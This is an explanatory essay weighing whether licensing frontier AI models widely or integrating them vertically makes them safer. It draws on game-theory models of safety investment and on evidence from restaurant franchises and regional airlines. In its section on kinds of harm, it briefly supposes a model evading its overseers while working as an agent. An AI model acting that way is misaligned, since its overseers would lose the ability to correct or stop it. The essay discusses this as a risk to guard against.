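# Whether licensing frontier models widely or integrating them vertically makes AI safer

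## How frontier models reach their users

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The developer, the firm that trains the model, decides how others can use it. It can let other companies sell the model and build their own products on it, or it can keep the model inside products that it runs itself. People disagree about which choice is safer, partly because they disagree about facts, such as who would notice a criminal customer, and partly because they disagree about which harm matters most.

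A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it answers. The smallest of the models that Apple introduced in June 2026 has 3 billion weights and runs on the user's own device. Frontier models are far larger and need racks of specialised chips. Because weights are stored as a file, anyone who has a copy and the chips can run the model without asking the developer, and can train it further, including to remove its safeguards.

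An API (application programming interface) is a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. A company with API access to a model sends it text (the prompt) over the internet and gets an answer back, usually paying by the amount of text. The model is hosted, which means it runs on servers that someone other than the customer operates, and the customer never gets access to the weights.

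### The range of arrangements

A developer may use a model only internally, to write code or do research, and might one day never release its best models. More often, it puts the model into a first-party product that it operates and sells under its own name, such as Anthropic's Claude applications.

A developer that sells access through an API gives up some of that closeness. Some API customers use the model for their own staff. Others are intermediaries between the developer and the end user, such as cloud companies that resell access, app makers, and device makers. An intermediary may put its own brand on the product, leaving users unaware of whose model they are using.

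Most of these deals are hosted licences, which let the customer call a model that runs on the developer's or a cloud partner's servers. A weight-transfer licence goes much further, because the customer receives the weights and runs the model itself.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who runs the servers | Who can read the traffic | Who knows the end user | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
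| Internal use only | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer (its own staff) | Developer |
| First-party products only | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Direct API | Developer | Developer | Developer | The customer | Developer, for one customer or for all |
| Cloud resale, developer operates | Developer | Developer, on its own or the cloud firm's machines | Developer | The customer | Developer; the cloud firm can cut off its own customers |
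| Cloud resale, cloud firm operates | Developer, with a copy at the cloud firm | Cloud firm | Cloud firm; the developer if the contract allows | The customer | Cloud firm directly; developer through its contract |
| Embedded under another firm's brand | Developer or brand owner | Either, or a cloud firm | Normally whoever runs the servers | Brand owner | Brand owner; the developer too if it runs the servers |
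| Weight-transfer licence | Developer and licensee | Licensee | Licensee | Licensee or its customers | Licensee; the developer only by enforcing the contract |

Even when a developer sells access through its own API, it knows which company pays but often knows nothing about the end users. In some cloud deals, it also no longer runs the servers or sees the traffic. It loses its own ability to stop the model only when a licensee has the weights.

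Cloud resale takes up two rows because cloud firms do it in different ways, sometimes within one cloud. On Microsoft's Azure, InfoQ (2026) reported, Microsoft itself operates the models of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Azure customers can buy Claude as well, but there Anthropic does the operating. For some Claude models the customer can have Anthropic run the model on Microsoft's machines; the rest, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, run only on Anthropic's own infrastructure. (Foundry is the Azure service through which Microsoft sells access to AI models.)

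A developer can still monitor the use of its model when the model runs on another company's machines. Even on Microsoft's machines, Anthropic processes the prompts, reviews what its safety systems flag, and keeps the scores from those systems on its own servers. Some buyers seem to dislike this. An engineer quoted by InfoQ thought that German companies would approve OpenAI's models on Azure much more easily, because Microsoft runs them. One remark on LinkedIn is weak evidence, but if it is typical, business customers tend to prefer deals in which the developer sees less.

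Amazon's cloud division offers both kinds of resale for the same model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, AWS (2026) announced access through Bedrock and through Claude Platform on AWS. Bedrock is Amazon's own service for running models and keeps customers' data within Amazon's infrastructure. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS, and Amazon only handles the billing.

Access to the Bedrock traffic changed within months. At launch, AWS required customers of Fable 5 to agree to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. According to AWS's later European documentation, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon stores and reviews that traffic itself and does not pass it to the developer. The fourth column of the table therefore depends on contract terms as much as on technology. Some customers also have zero data retention, an agreement that the provider does not keep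 prompts and answers after processing a request, so nobody can read them later.

Several parties may also be able to cut off access to a model. AWS reserves the right to suspend a customer's access to any model on Bedrock, the developer can withdraw a model from sale, and a government can force a withdrawal. InfoQ (2026) reported that a US order took Fable 5 out of general release in June.

### Broad licensing and vertical integration

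Broad licensing means letting many intermediaries sell, host or build on a model under contract. Every route in the table from the direct API downwards counts as broad licensing, provided there are many intermediaries. Vertical integration means the developer itself runs the products through which people use the model. First-party products are the clearest example, and internal use is the extreme case, in which the developer is the only user.

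The number of licensees matters. A developer that sells API access to a dozen vetted partners uses the same technology as one that sells to anyone with a credit card, but it can know each partner by name. Such narrow licensing may be closer to vertical integration than to an open API when it comes to misuse.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. OpenAI has done this with its gpt-oss models, which Amazon also hosts on Bedrock alongside OpenAI's closed models. The download may come with a licence, but the developer has no list of customers and cannot recall the copies. A weight-transfer licensee, by contrast, is a known company that has signed an agreement. The developer can sue it and can bind it to flow-down terms, which an intermediary must impose on its own customers.

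A government licence to develop AI is a separate matter, because the state grants it to the developer. A state could require one whether the developer licenses its models widely or integrates them vertically.

A firm can both license broadly and integrate vertically. In November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, Claude Fable 5.2 was generally available in Anthropic's own applications, on its developer platform, and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Claude Mythos 5.2 was available only to approved partners.

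At the June launch, AWS explained that Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 without the safeguards. Those safeguards hand harmful requests in fields such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic was thus distributing one model broadly with safeguards and narrowly without them.

The labels "integrated" and "licensed" therefore apply only to a particular model, with particular safeguards, offered through a particular channel, and not to Anthropic as a company. Fable 5.2 alone appears in several rows of the table.

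### A hard case: Apple and Gemini

Apple's deal with Google fits these definitions even less neatly. In a joint statement that Google (2026) published on 12 January, the companies announced a multi-year collaboration in which the next generation of Apple Foundation Models would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple Foundation Models power Apple's AI features and its assistant Siri. The features would still run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for requests too demanding for a phone. On its face, the deal embedded Google's model under Apple's brand, on Apple's servers.

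In June, Apple described five models. Two run on the user's device and two on servers with Apple's own chips. The fifth and most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, handles complex reasoning and tasks in which the model operates other software. To run it, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Nvidia chips in Google's data centres.

It is not entirely clear how much of Gemini is in these models. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, told reporters that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its own customers. Amar Subramanya, who works on AI at Apple, said that four of the five were trained on proprietary data and "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. Subramanya said the fifth model is similar in quality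 to Gemini's frontier models, which does not establish whether it was derived from them.

These remarks are consistent with the phrase "based on" from January if Google gave Apple something that it sells to nobody else. *Apple Can 'Distill' Google's Big Gemini Model*, a report in The Information from earlier in the year, suggests that it did. A person with direct knowledge of the deal said that Apple has complete access to Gemini in its own data centres and can use it to produce smaller models. If so, Google has granted something close to a weight-transfer licence for a frontier model. However, that unnamed person is the only source for the claim, and *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* noted that the companies did not disclose the financial terms when they announced the deal.

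Apple and Google both say that nobody sees users' queries. "They're never accessible to anyone," Federighi said of the requests in Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). Google's machines use confidential computing, in which the chips keep data encrypted even while they work on it, so that the machine's owner cannot read it. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) state in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google's side of the system allows no privileged runtime access, meaning that no administrator can get into a machine while it handles requests.

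Apple keeps control of the software. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, its devices will trust only server software that Apple has cryptographically approved, wherever the server is. Apple also keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the system, and it can add entries but not delete them.

These are the companies' own descriptions of their product. They deserve more weight than an ordinary privacy promise because Apple committed to publishing the software for inspection and letting outside researchers test live machines. Apple also admitted in June that the full protections on Google's cloud would arrive only gradually over the summer. In July, 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features* (2026) reported that Apple had since begun asking users' permission before certain features send data to Google Cloud.

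These are the answers to the table's five questions. Apple holds the weights of its own models and perhaps a copy of Gemini. It runs the servers for two of the models, and for the fifth it runs its software on Google's machines. If the design works, no one reads the traffic. Apple knows the end user. Apple can switch the system off by withdrawing approval of the software. Google could presumably withdraw its machines, subject to a contract outsiders have not seen, but that would stop only the most demanding features.

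The definitions still work when applied to each model separately. Apple trains the Apple Foundation Models and decides where they go, so it is their vertically integrated developer. Google develops Gemini and has licensed it in some deep form to a single intermediary, while selling it widely to others. However, confidential computing makes it possible to serve a very large public without either the developer or the host being able to see any requests. This protects privacy but makes misuse harder to catch through monitoring. It also means that the usual assumption that whoever runs the servers can read the traffic, which is built into the table's row for embedded models, doesn't always hold.

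### Five kinds of harm

"Safer" is too vague a term unless the harm is specified. At least five kinds of harm are at stake, and an arrangement that reduces one may increase another.

The most familiar harm is deliberate misuse, in which someone uses a model to help break into a network, run a fraud or make a weapon. It is downstream misuse when that person is an intermediary, an intermediary's customer, or an intruder who got in through either. The columns on traffic and on the end user matter most here, because a developer can hardly refuse a customer it doesn't know about.

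Faulty products can hurt people unintentionally. For example, a medical app might recommend the wrong dose, or an AI agent with access to a company's files might delete the wrong ones. The fault may lie in the model or in what an intermediary built around it, and each kind of fault needs a different repair by a different firm. How long people stay exposed depends on patch latency, the time from the discovery of a fault until the last affected user has the fix.

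Licensing one model widely creates a risk that many systems will fail together. If three unrelated companies build a hospital's triage tool, a bank's fraud filter and a city's dispatch software on the same model, one flaw or outage can take down all three in the same hour. Even a market with hundreds of sellers can depend on very few models. Vertical integration does not remove this risk by itself, since a single first-party product with a billion users is also a common point of failure.

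The people responsible for a model lose control of it when they can no longer correct or stop it. Thieves might copy the weights, and every additional firm that holds them is another place to steal from. The model might also evade its overseers while working as an agent with access to computers. Keeping the model inside the developer helps prevent theft but helps much less against evasion, which can happen in the developer's own systems, where fewer outsiders could notice.

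The last harm, the concentration of power in a few hands, can occur without a malfunction or a criminal. A firm that owned both the best model and the products that everyone relied on could decide which other businesses survive. One way to do this is foreclosure, in which a supplier refuses to supply firms that compete with its own products, or supplies them less well. A government that could command such a firm would have the same power. One company's ability to read all the traffic and shut off any user helps against fraudsters and bioterrorists, but it increases the danger from concentrated power.

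## Who has a reason to pay for safety

Making a model safer costs money. The developer has to collect examples of bad behaviour, train the model to avoid it, and pay people to attack the model before criminals do. How much of this work a developer does depends partly on how much of the benefit it receives, and that share differs between a developer that runs its own products and one that licenses its model to others.

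A deployer is an intermediary that builds its own product on a developer's model, such as software that summarises doctors' notes for hospitals. If the developer trains the model to stop inventing drug doses, this deployer benefits, and so does every other deployer whose product touches on medicine. The developer gets back only what it can add to their fees, so it will skip some safety work that would be worth its cost to the developer and deployers together. A firm that owned the model and all the products would count the whole benefit and do that work.

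Suppose safety training costs a developer $10 million and saves each of five deployers $3 million in accident costs. If the developer can recover half of those savings through fees, it would earn only $7.5 million, so it won't pay for the training. A firm that merged the developer with all five deployers would save the full $15 million, so it would.

This is the main economic argument for vertical integration, but each step is open to doubt. The developer's training may not suit some deployers. Deployers may do the work the developer leaves undone. The merged firm counts all the benefits to itself, but these may be much smaller than the benefits to the public, and it no longer has to win customers from rival deployers. Two recent models from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, help show which of these doubts matter, though they are based on assumptions and contain no data about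 real firms.

### One developer and one deployer

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) models a game in which a developer and then a deployer improve a product. The argument works best in the simplest version of the game, where safety is a single number that starts at zero. The developer raises it to x at a cost of x², and the deployer then raises it to y at a cost of (y − x)². Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals y, and the two firms share it. The full version adds performance as a second quality that the firms pay to improve.

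If the developer and deployer split the revenue equally, each extra unit of safety earns the deployer half a unit of revenue, so it keeps investing until the next unit would cost more than that. It reaches this point after adding 0.25, whatever the starting level. The developer has the same incentive and also adds 0.25. The product's safety level ends up at 0.5, and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

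A merged firm would keep all the revenue, so it would invest 0.5 at each stage. In this example, that would double safety to 1.0 and raise combined profit from 0.375 to 0.5. Laufer and colleagues do not analyse a merger, but these results follow directly from their formulas. When separate, the developer and deployer underinvest equally because each pays the full cost of its own work but receives half of the return.

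The deployer in this game has no competitors, however, and most deployers do.

### Five deployers that compete

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one developer that serves several competing deployers. The paper's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such an accident costs the agency money, through lost reputation or fines. The developer loses nothing directly. The firms move in this order:

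1. The developer decides how much to invest in safety, n.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much to invest in safety itself, k.
4. The deployers decide how much to produce, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

Investment here means data for safety training. Each deployer ends up with an effective safety level of k + n^ρ. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the developer's general-purpose data carries over to the deployer's particular task. If ρ is 0.5, then 100 units of the developer's data are worth as much to a deployer as 10 units of its own. But the developer's 100 units help every deployer at once, while a deployer's own data helps nobody else. (The baseline safety of the model, before any extra training, counts as one unit of n.)

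Accidents become rarer as the effective level, k + n^ρ, rises. The part of their cost per unit of output that more training could remove is b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where b is the size of the penalty and β is how fast training reduces it. At β = 1, doubling the effective level halves this part of the cost.

The developer invests in safety only because a safer model earns higher fees. It bargains with each deployer over the gain from their deal and receives a share φ, its bargaining power. By then it has already spent its safety budget, so the deployers don't need to offer a fee that covers that spending.

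Tsoy solves the game backwards, from the last move to the first. Each deployer turns out to have a target for its effective level. It looks at what the developer has supplied and tops it up to the target, which is

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of a unit of the deployer's data and A measures how strongly the deployer's profit responds to its cost per unit of output.

Competition affects the safety target through A. Take five deployers whose products are close substitutes, with γ = 0.8 on a scale from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. If one cuts its costs by a cent per unit, its profit rises by about 1.41 cents for every unit it was selling, because it can expand at the others' expense. The other four together lose about 1.03 cents, so the industry gains only 0.38 cents. Since a deployer ignores its rivals' losses, it values safety about 3.67 times as highly as the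 industry does. With β = 1, the target grows with the square root of that figure, so the deployers aim for 1.91 times the level that would maximise industry profit, the combined profit of the developer and all the deployers.

The developer, by contrast, invests too little. As long as the deployers add safety data of their own, the developer's work is worth exactly what it saves them on that data, and the developer receives only the share φ of that saving. With φ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, it receives half the reward and so invests a quarter (0.5²) of what the firms would choose if they coordinated.

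That figure is for subscription fees, under which a deployer pays the running cost of its use plus a fixed sum. Developers usually bill per token, a small chunk of text, and these fees make the shortfall worse because they raise a deployer's cost on every sale and weaken it against its rivals. In the example, the deployer loses $1.41 for each dollar of profit the developer collects, so the two settle on a lower fee, and the developer invests only about an eighth of the coordinated amount.

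None of this makes the products less safe as long as the deployers are still investing. Suppose their target is 60 units and the developer can gather data at a tenth of the price they pay. Under subscription fees, the developer invests 156 units, although 625 would be best for the industry. Its work is then worth 12.5 units to each deployer instead of 25, so each deployer makes up the difference by buying 12.5 more units itself and still reaches 60. The industry spends about 7 percent more than it needs to for the same level of safety.

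### When only the developer invests

Deployers stop investing in safety if the developer already supplies their whole target. This can happen when there are many deployers, since the developer can charge each one for the same work, or when the developer's data is cheap enough. In the example, the developer's data would have to cost less than one forty-eighth as much as the deployers' data. Since deployers no longer add to the developer's work, the products are less safe if the developer holds back.

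The developer collects only half of what its work is worth to its customers, which weakens its incentive to invest. But those customers are competing, so they value safety 3.67 times as highly as the industry as a whole does, and they will pay accordingly. Half of 3.67 is more than one, so the developer invests more than the amount that would maximise industry profit, in this case 1.50 times as much.

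The developer still invests only 0.70 times the amount that would maximize what Tsoy calls market welfare, which is industry profit plus consumers' gains from the products. Consumers gain when lower costs lead to lower prices, but nobody pays the developer for that gain.

The balance between the two effects depends on how alike the products are, which γ measures. With five deployers and equal bargaining power, the industry would choose more safety than separate firms do if γ were below 0.4. A developer whose model goes into a legal assistant, a video game and a tractor meets that condition because its customers hardly compete with each other, while one that supplies five rival coding tools does not.

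### What a merger would change

The coordinated industry in these comparisons only approximates a merged firm. Its members agree on safety and fees but still compete for sales, so some of what they save on accidents goes to customers as lower prices. A firm that owned all five products would keep more of the saving and so have a stronger reason to invest. Tsoy does not work out that case, but the same demand and cost functions give the figures in the "full merger" column below. The first row shows the example with the developer's data at a tenth of the deployers' price, and the second at a hundredth.

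| Effective safety level of each product | Separate firms, subscription fees | Coordinated for industry profit | Full merger | Coordinated for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers top up | 60 | 31 | 40 | 55 |
| Only the developer invests | 77 | 63 | 73 | 91 |

In the first row, the merger cuts safety by a third, although the developer's part of the merged firm does four times as much safety work as the separate developer did. A licensing developer does invest too little, as the argument for integration assumes, but integration here makes the products less safe. The second row is close to a tie, and the merger would increase safety if the products were a little less alike, with γ below about 0.65.

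These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates, since nobody has measured γ or ρ for products built on frontier models. Tsoy also assumes that access to the model gives a deployer an advantage too small to drive rivals out of business, but concedes that this may fail in fast-moving industries, which is a large concession for frontier models.

More competition doesn't always make AI safer, because it reduces the profits that make a cost reduction worth having. If their products were unrelated, the same five deployers would each aim for about 81 units of safety instead of 60. Competition leads deployers to aim for more safety than their industry would choose as a group, but it can also lower the level they all aim for.

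The table is also based on the assumption that the merger ends competition, which it need not do. If several developers each ran their own products and competed for the same users, each would take the full benefit of its safety work into account and could also attract customers through that work. Tsoy does not model such a market, which is probably the most favorable one for integration. Competition between the big developers' own chatbots looks much like this.

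Rival developers seem to matter less while the deployers stay independent. Tsoy argues that they would push fees down without changing anyone's safety investment, provided that switching between developers is costly. If switching were free, the developers would compete away all their profit. It is doubtful that switching is costly where a cloud firm sells several developers' models side by side, as Amazon does.

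### Rules for one firm or for both

A merger can fix a shortfall in safety work, but a government could also require more of it. Laufer and colleagues found that a weak rule aimed at the deployer alone can make the product less safe, even though deployers seem like the natural target because they know how their customers use the product.

Without regulation, the two firms reach a safety level of 0.5. If a regulator forbids the deployer to sell anything below 0.4, safety falls to 0.4, because the developer can now stop its safety work altogether. The deployer then has to raise the product from zero to 0.4 by itself. This costs it 0.16 and brings in 0.2, and it accepts because a profit of 0.04 is better than none. The developer also receives 0.2 and spends nothing, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.2.

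With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. Higher floors raise it but leave the deployer with almost no profit. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compared the weak rule to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks.

In the revised version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues proved that for every game with quadratic costs in which both firms would have invested in safety and performance anyway, some weak rule on deployers backfires. They also simulated 49,686 games under three bargaining rules over how to split the revenue, and found backfiring under all three. A rule that applies to the developer alone never backfires.

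Safety rules that apply to both firms can do much better. Suppose the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1.0. Safety doubles, and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Without the rules, neither firm would have done this much for safety, because it could not trust the other to do its part.

These are the levels a merged firm would choose. So even where the underinvestment argument holds, it doesn't show that integration is necessary, because a well-judged pair of rules gets the same result and leaves the deployer independent. A licence might also get that result if it set minimum safety work for both sides and each could check on the other. Laufer and colleagues suggest that richer contracts could beat a plain revenue split, but leave the details to later work. The hard part is finding the right levels, because a regulator would have to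 guess at two companies' costs, while a merged firm could work from its own accounts.

Tsoy does not find that the rule backfires, and attributes the difference to the earlier paper's quadratic costs and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. The shape of the costs seems to explain most of the difference. In the game with two firms, the deployer adds 0.25 regardless of the level it gets from the developer. If the developer does less, the product gets worse and earns less. The developer gains from a rule that forces the deployer to make up the shortfall. Tsoy's deployers would make up the shortfall and reach 60 without a rule, so a floor of 50 gives the developer nothing to exploit. This would be true even with a single deployer.

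By the same logic, requiring the developer to invest more in safety may achieve less than it seems to. If a regulator made the developer in the example invest 625 units instead of 156, the deployers would cut their own investment and the products' safety would stay at 60, though the industry would save some money. The rule would make the products safer only if it required more than 3,600 units, because the developer's investment alone would then take them past the deployers' target.

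Which model is more accurate probably depends on the type of fault. A travel agency can collect its own examples of bad legal advice and train them away, much as Tsoy supposes. But Laufer points out in Fast Company Middle East that a company building medical software cannot easily find a vulnerability inherited from the underlying model. The formula k + n^ρ overstates how well deployers can fix such faults, because it implies that a deployer can reach any level of safety by spending enough of its own money. If deployers can't make up for the developer's shortfall in safety, the public is exposed to it, and the case for integration, or for rules on the developer, is much stronger.

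### Harm that falls on other people

So far "too much" and "too little" safety have mostly referred to profit. Even market welfare, in the main version of Tsoy's model, leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. An appendix adds the harm that the firms' fines do not cover, which can reverse the result. In the example, the deployers' 60 units are slightly more than the 55 that maximize market welfare. If training can remove the uncovered harm, 60 becomes too little once that harm exceeds about 22 percent of what an accident costs the deployer. If the uncovered harm equals the deployer's cost, the right level is about 75.

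A merged firm would still aim for 40, because it too would leave out any harm that nobody charges it for. Integration makes a firm count the benefits that used to go to its business partners, but it gives the firm no reason to count benefits to strangers.

Safer products cost less to supply, so firms sell more of them. If some accidents happen no matter how much the firms train, higher sales mean more of those accidents. Tsoy shows in the appendix that the best level of investment can then be lower than before. This seems unlikely to matter much for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, but it might for an agent that can delete files.

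*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), another theoretical paper, is more pessimistic about deployers. In the paper, a deployer pays the whole cost of checking its AI's work but bears only part of the harm when something goes wrong, and the checking also produces tools, precedents and knowledge that others can use. As the deployer's share of the harm shrinks towards zero, so does the checking. Tsoy's deployers invest heavily because they pay for their accidents and their data helps no one else. If safety knowledge does spread between deployers, integration has an advantage, since a merged firm would use what it learned in one product to improve the rest, although it would still need a reason to care about the harm.

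The law can give companies a reason to pay for safety. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the economics of accident law, which predicts that any party that bears none of the loss will take too little care. But merely moving part of an existing cost from deployers to the developer may change nothing. Tsoy finds that a developer that charges per token would pass its share back to them through higher fees, and everyone would invest as before.

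All of this concerns faulty products and frequent, fairly small accidents. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, and the formula for accident costs would fit them poorly because it assumes that more data brings steady, predictable improvement. That assumption is plausible for rude answers but much less so for a model that evades its overseers. Neither Tsoy's model nor the two-firm game is evidence about loss of control or weapons.

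Customers can also give a developer a reason to pay for safety. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), Gertz and Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expect businesses and governments to demand more safety than consumers do. In the consumer market, they argue, buyers know much less than sellers about the risks, and some of the risks fall on people who aren't buyers. This favours licensing to the extent that licensees are hospitals and banks with reputations to protect, and less so when they are small app makers. However, a developer that integrates vertically can also sell its own products to hospitals and banks.

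Careful buyers mostly pay for their own safety, though. A hospital will pay more for a model that gets doses right, but it has little reason to pay more for one that refuses to help another company's customer write malware.

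## Evidence from firms that both own and license their outlets

No one seems to have measured whether a frontier model does less harm in its developer's own products than in those of licensees. But many restaurant chains and airlines run part of their business themselves and leave the rest to other firms, so economists can compare the two. These comparisons are mostly relevant to faulty products and slow responses to problems. They show little about deliberate misuse, because few franchisees license a restaurant brand intending to misuse it.

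### Restaurants that share a brand

A franchise is a licence to run an outlet under a chain's name. In Los Angeles in the 1990s, Burger King owned some of its restaurants, while independent franchisees ran others that looked the same to customers. Someone who got ill at one might avoid them all, so a franchisee with a dirty kitchen bore only part of the lost sales. This gave franchisees a reason to free-ride on the brand's good name by spending too little on hygiene.

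Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, looked for free-riding in 127,111 county inspections of 24,304 restaurants between July 1995 and December 1998. Chains accounted for 2,632 of the restaurants. Inspectors scored restaurants out of 100, deducting 5 points for food at the wrong temperature, 3 for evidence of cockroaches and 2 for a working but dirty toilet. Customers rarely saw the results until January 1998, when the county began issuing grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows.

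Before each outlet had its own grade card, franchised restaurants scored about a point lower on hygiene than company-owned ones. Afterwards, the difference was negligible on average, and at Burger King it fell from 4.89 points to 0.1. The gap should have closed in this way if franchisees had kept dirtier kitchens because customers couldn't tell the outlets apart.

The size of the original gap depends a lot on which restaurants are compared:

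| Comparison, before the grade cards | Franchised score minus company-owned score |
|---|---|
| Simple averages, all chains | About −1 |
| Simple averages, Burger King only | −4.89 |
| Adjusted for area and type of restaurant | −0.6 |
| Also adjusted for which of the ten largest chains it belonged to | −0.71 |
| Restaurants with equal scores after the cards | −1.6 |
| The same, within a single city | Not clearly different from zero |
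| Restaurants listed in the Zagat guide | +4.43, but not clearly different from zero |

Most of these gaps are small. A 0.7-point difference is less than the deduction for a dirty toilet, and two inspections of the same restaurant differed by 8.8 points on average.

The study's main weakness is that chains chose which restaurants to franchise. Restaurants that changed hands before the cards arrived don't fit the theory well. The average score of 34 restaurants that went from franchisees to the company rose from 79.6 to 80.9, as expected, but the average for 20 that went the other way rose more, from 78.9 to 83.2. Jin and Leslie suggest that new owners of either kind make improvements at first. Jin and Leslie also had to guess who was a franchisee from whether the owner's name looked like a person's or a company's, though their results held up when they treated the unclear cases differently.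 The study is fairly good evidence that free-riding happened, but weak evidence that it did much damage.

Belonging to a chain mattered more than who owned the outlet. Chain restaurants scored 3.7 points higher than similar independent ones, so even franchised outlets did better than restaurants with no brand to protect.

Publishing the grades probably mattered more still. The average score for all restaurants rose from 76.77 before the cards to 89.62 after them, although an earlier change in the scoring rules may explain part of the rise. *The Effects of Information on Product Quality* (Leslie and Jin, 2003), an earlier paper on the same policy, found that the cards also reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness, and the later paper puts that reduction at 20 percent. Inspections alone had achieved much less, because inspectors could not fine anyone and closed restaurants only in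 extreme cases.

Safety work on an AI product is about as hard for customers to see as the state of a restaurant's kitchen. When an intermediary sells a model under the developer's name, as the cloud firms do with Claude, the intermediary's carelessness can also damage a brand that others share. An app maker that sells under its own name has less opportunity to free-ride on a shared brand. If its users don't know whose model they are using, the developer, rather than the app maker, may escape blame for a bad answer.

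A restaurant chain has to send someone to inspect each kitchen, whereas a developer that hosts its model can often monitor the traffic and change the model for every customer at once. This should make free-riding easier to prevent under a hosted licence than under a franchise. However, the developer can't see whether a hospital's staff check the model's answers before acting on them, so this kind of effort is as hard to observe as it is in restaurants.

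The kind of licensee may matter too. Food Manufacturing's *Who Owns That Restaurant?* describes a study of health-code violations at 1,492 quick-service restaurants in the southeastern United States. The researchers found more violations at family-owned franchises than at others, though they had expected families to run cleaner restaurants to protect their reputations. A developer that vets its licensees would therefore be unwise to assume that those who seem to have the most to lose will be the most careful.

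### Airlines in bad weather

Large US airlines sell tickets for short flights that smaller regional carriers operate under the large airlines' names. The large airlines own some of these carriers, but most are independent contractors, which are cheaper partly because they don't pay the large airlines' union-negotiated wages.

In *Does vertical integration affect firm performance?*, Forbes and Lederman (2010) found that owning the regional carrier at an airport reduced delays and cancellations on a large airline's own flights from there. This held even when they compared airlines at the same airport on the same day, and the advantage was greater in bad weather. However, airlines choose where to own a regional carrier, so some of the difference may reflect the reasons for that choice.

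The likely reason is a coordination problem. When a storm reduces the number of planes that can land, a large airline wants to delay or cancel its less valuable flights and give their landing slots to more valuable ones. It can do this freely with flights it controls, but needs an independent carrier's consent to move that carrier's flights. The carrier would have to rearrange its crews, while the large airline would get most of the benefit. The two firms must agree within hours, and their contract can't specify in advance which flights to delay or cancel in each storm.

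AI could produce similar emergencies. Suppose a developer discovers that a type of prompt makes its model write working malware, and wants every intermediary to switch off a popular feature that night. Each intermediary would lose sales, while most of the benefit would go to strangers. If the developer runs the servers, it already controls the equivalent of the landing slots and can restrict the model without asking the intermediaries. If a cloud firm runs the servers, or a licensee holds the weights, the developer may need that firm's cooperation, and the airline evidence then favours integration more strongly.

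A developer that acts without consulting anyone can cause accidents even when the model runs on its own servers. A sudden change to the model might break a hospital's software in a way that only the software's maker could have predicted. A firm that owned both the model and the software would probably discover the problem sooner.

### Contractors who did as well

The comparison between ownership and contracting also depends on the contractor. Forbes, Gil and Zanarone (2025), in *What Does Governance Do?*, studied 627,822 flights from early 2017. They compared flights that the same large airline sold on the same route, some with its own crews and some with a contractor's. The airline has the same control over landing slots for both, so any difference should come mostly from how each employer manages its staff.

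On ordinary days, the airline's own flights arrived about seven minutes earlier relative to schedule than the contractors' flights. The gap grew by about three minutes on days when officials restricted landings. Contractors with weaker relationships with the airline accounted for the gap, while those with a valuable long-term relationship were about as punctual as the airline itself.

The working paper includes a small model that might explain this. Suppose each unit of a crew's effort is worth 1 to the large airline and effort a costs a²/2, so the best level of effort is 1. An airline that employs the crew can pay for exactly that level. If a contractor employs the crew, the airline can reward the contractor only for punctuality. The airline then does best by paying out half of the value, which gets it half the best level of effort.

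The prospect of future business can fix this. Full effort adds 0.125 to the two firms' combined profit in each period, while their temptations to break the agreement add up to 0.5. The agreement therefore holds if the future is worth at least four periods of that extra profit, which is true when both firms value a dollar in the next period at 80 cents or more today. Below 75 cents, the relationship does no better than a one-off contract.

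The study has three limitations. Forbes and colleagues could not observe the value of a relationship directly, so they inferred it from the weather on the routes an airline gave each contractor, assuming that airlines give the stormiest routes to the partners they can rely on most. Contractors also fly different aircraft from the large airlines, so the researchers could not compare the two on the same model of plane. Finally, like the 2010 study, this one measures punctuality rather than accidents.

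Still, the finding that good contractors can match the owner weakens the case for AI developers having no licensees. It also favours licensing to a few long-term partners over licensing to everyone, because a cloud firm that expects to sell a developer's models for another ten years has much more to lose by ignoring an urgent request than someone who opened an account yesterday with a credit card.

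Owning a company without running it directly may bring only a small part of the benefit of integration. Flights run by a subsidiary of the large airline were more punctual than contractors' flights, but the difference was much smaller than for flights the airline ran itself. The same might be true of an AI developer that bought an app maker and left it alone.

In some industries, independent operators take more care. Forbes and colleagues cite Baker and Hubbard's 2004 study of American trucking, where a driver who owns the truck has a stronger reason to look after it than an employee. Shipping companies took over more of the trucks when on-board computers let them monitor the drivers. An app maker whose whole business depends on one product is in a similar position to the owner-driver. A developer's own product team may need closer supervision to be as careful, but the developer can supervise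 it easily when all the work passes through its servers.

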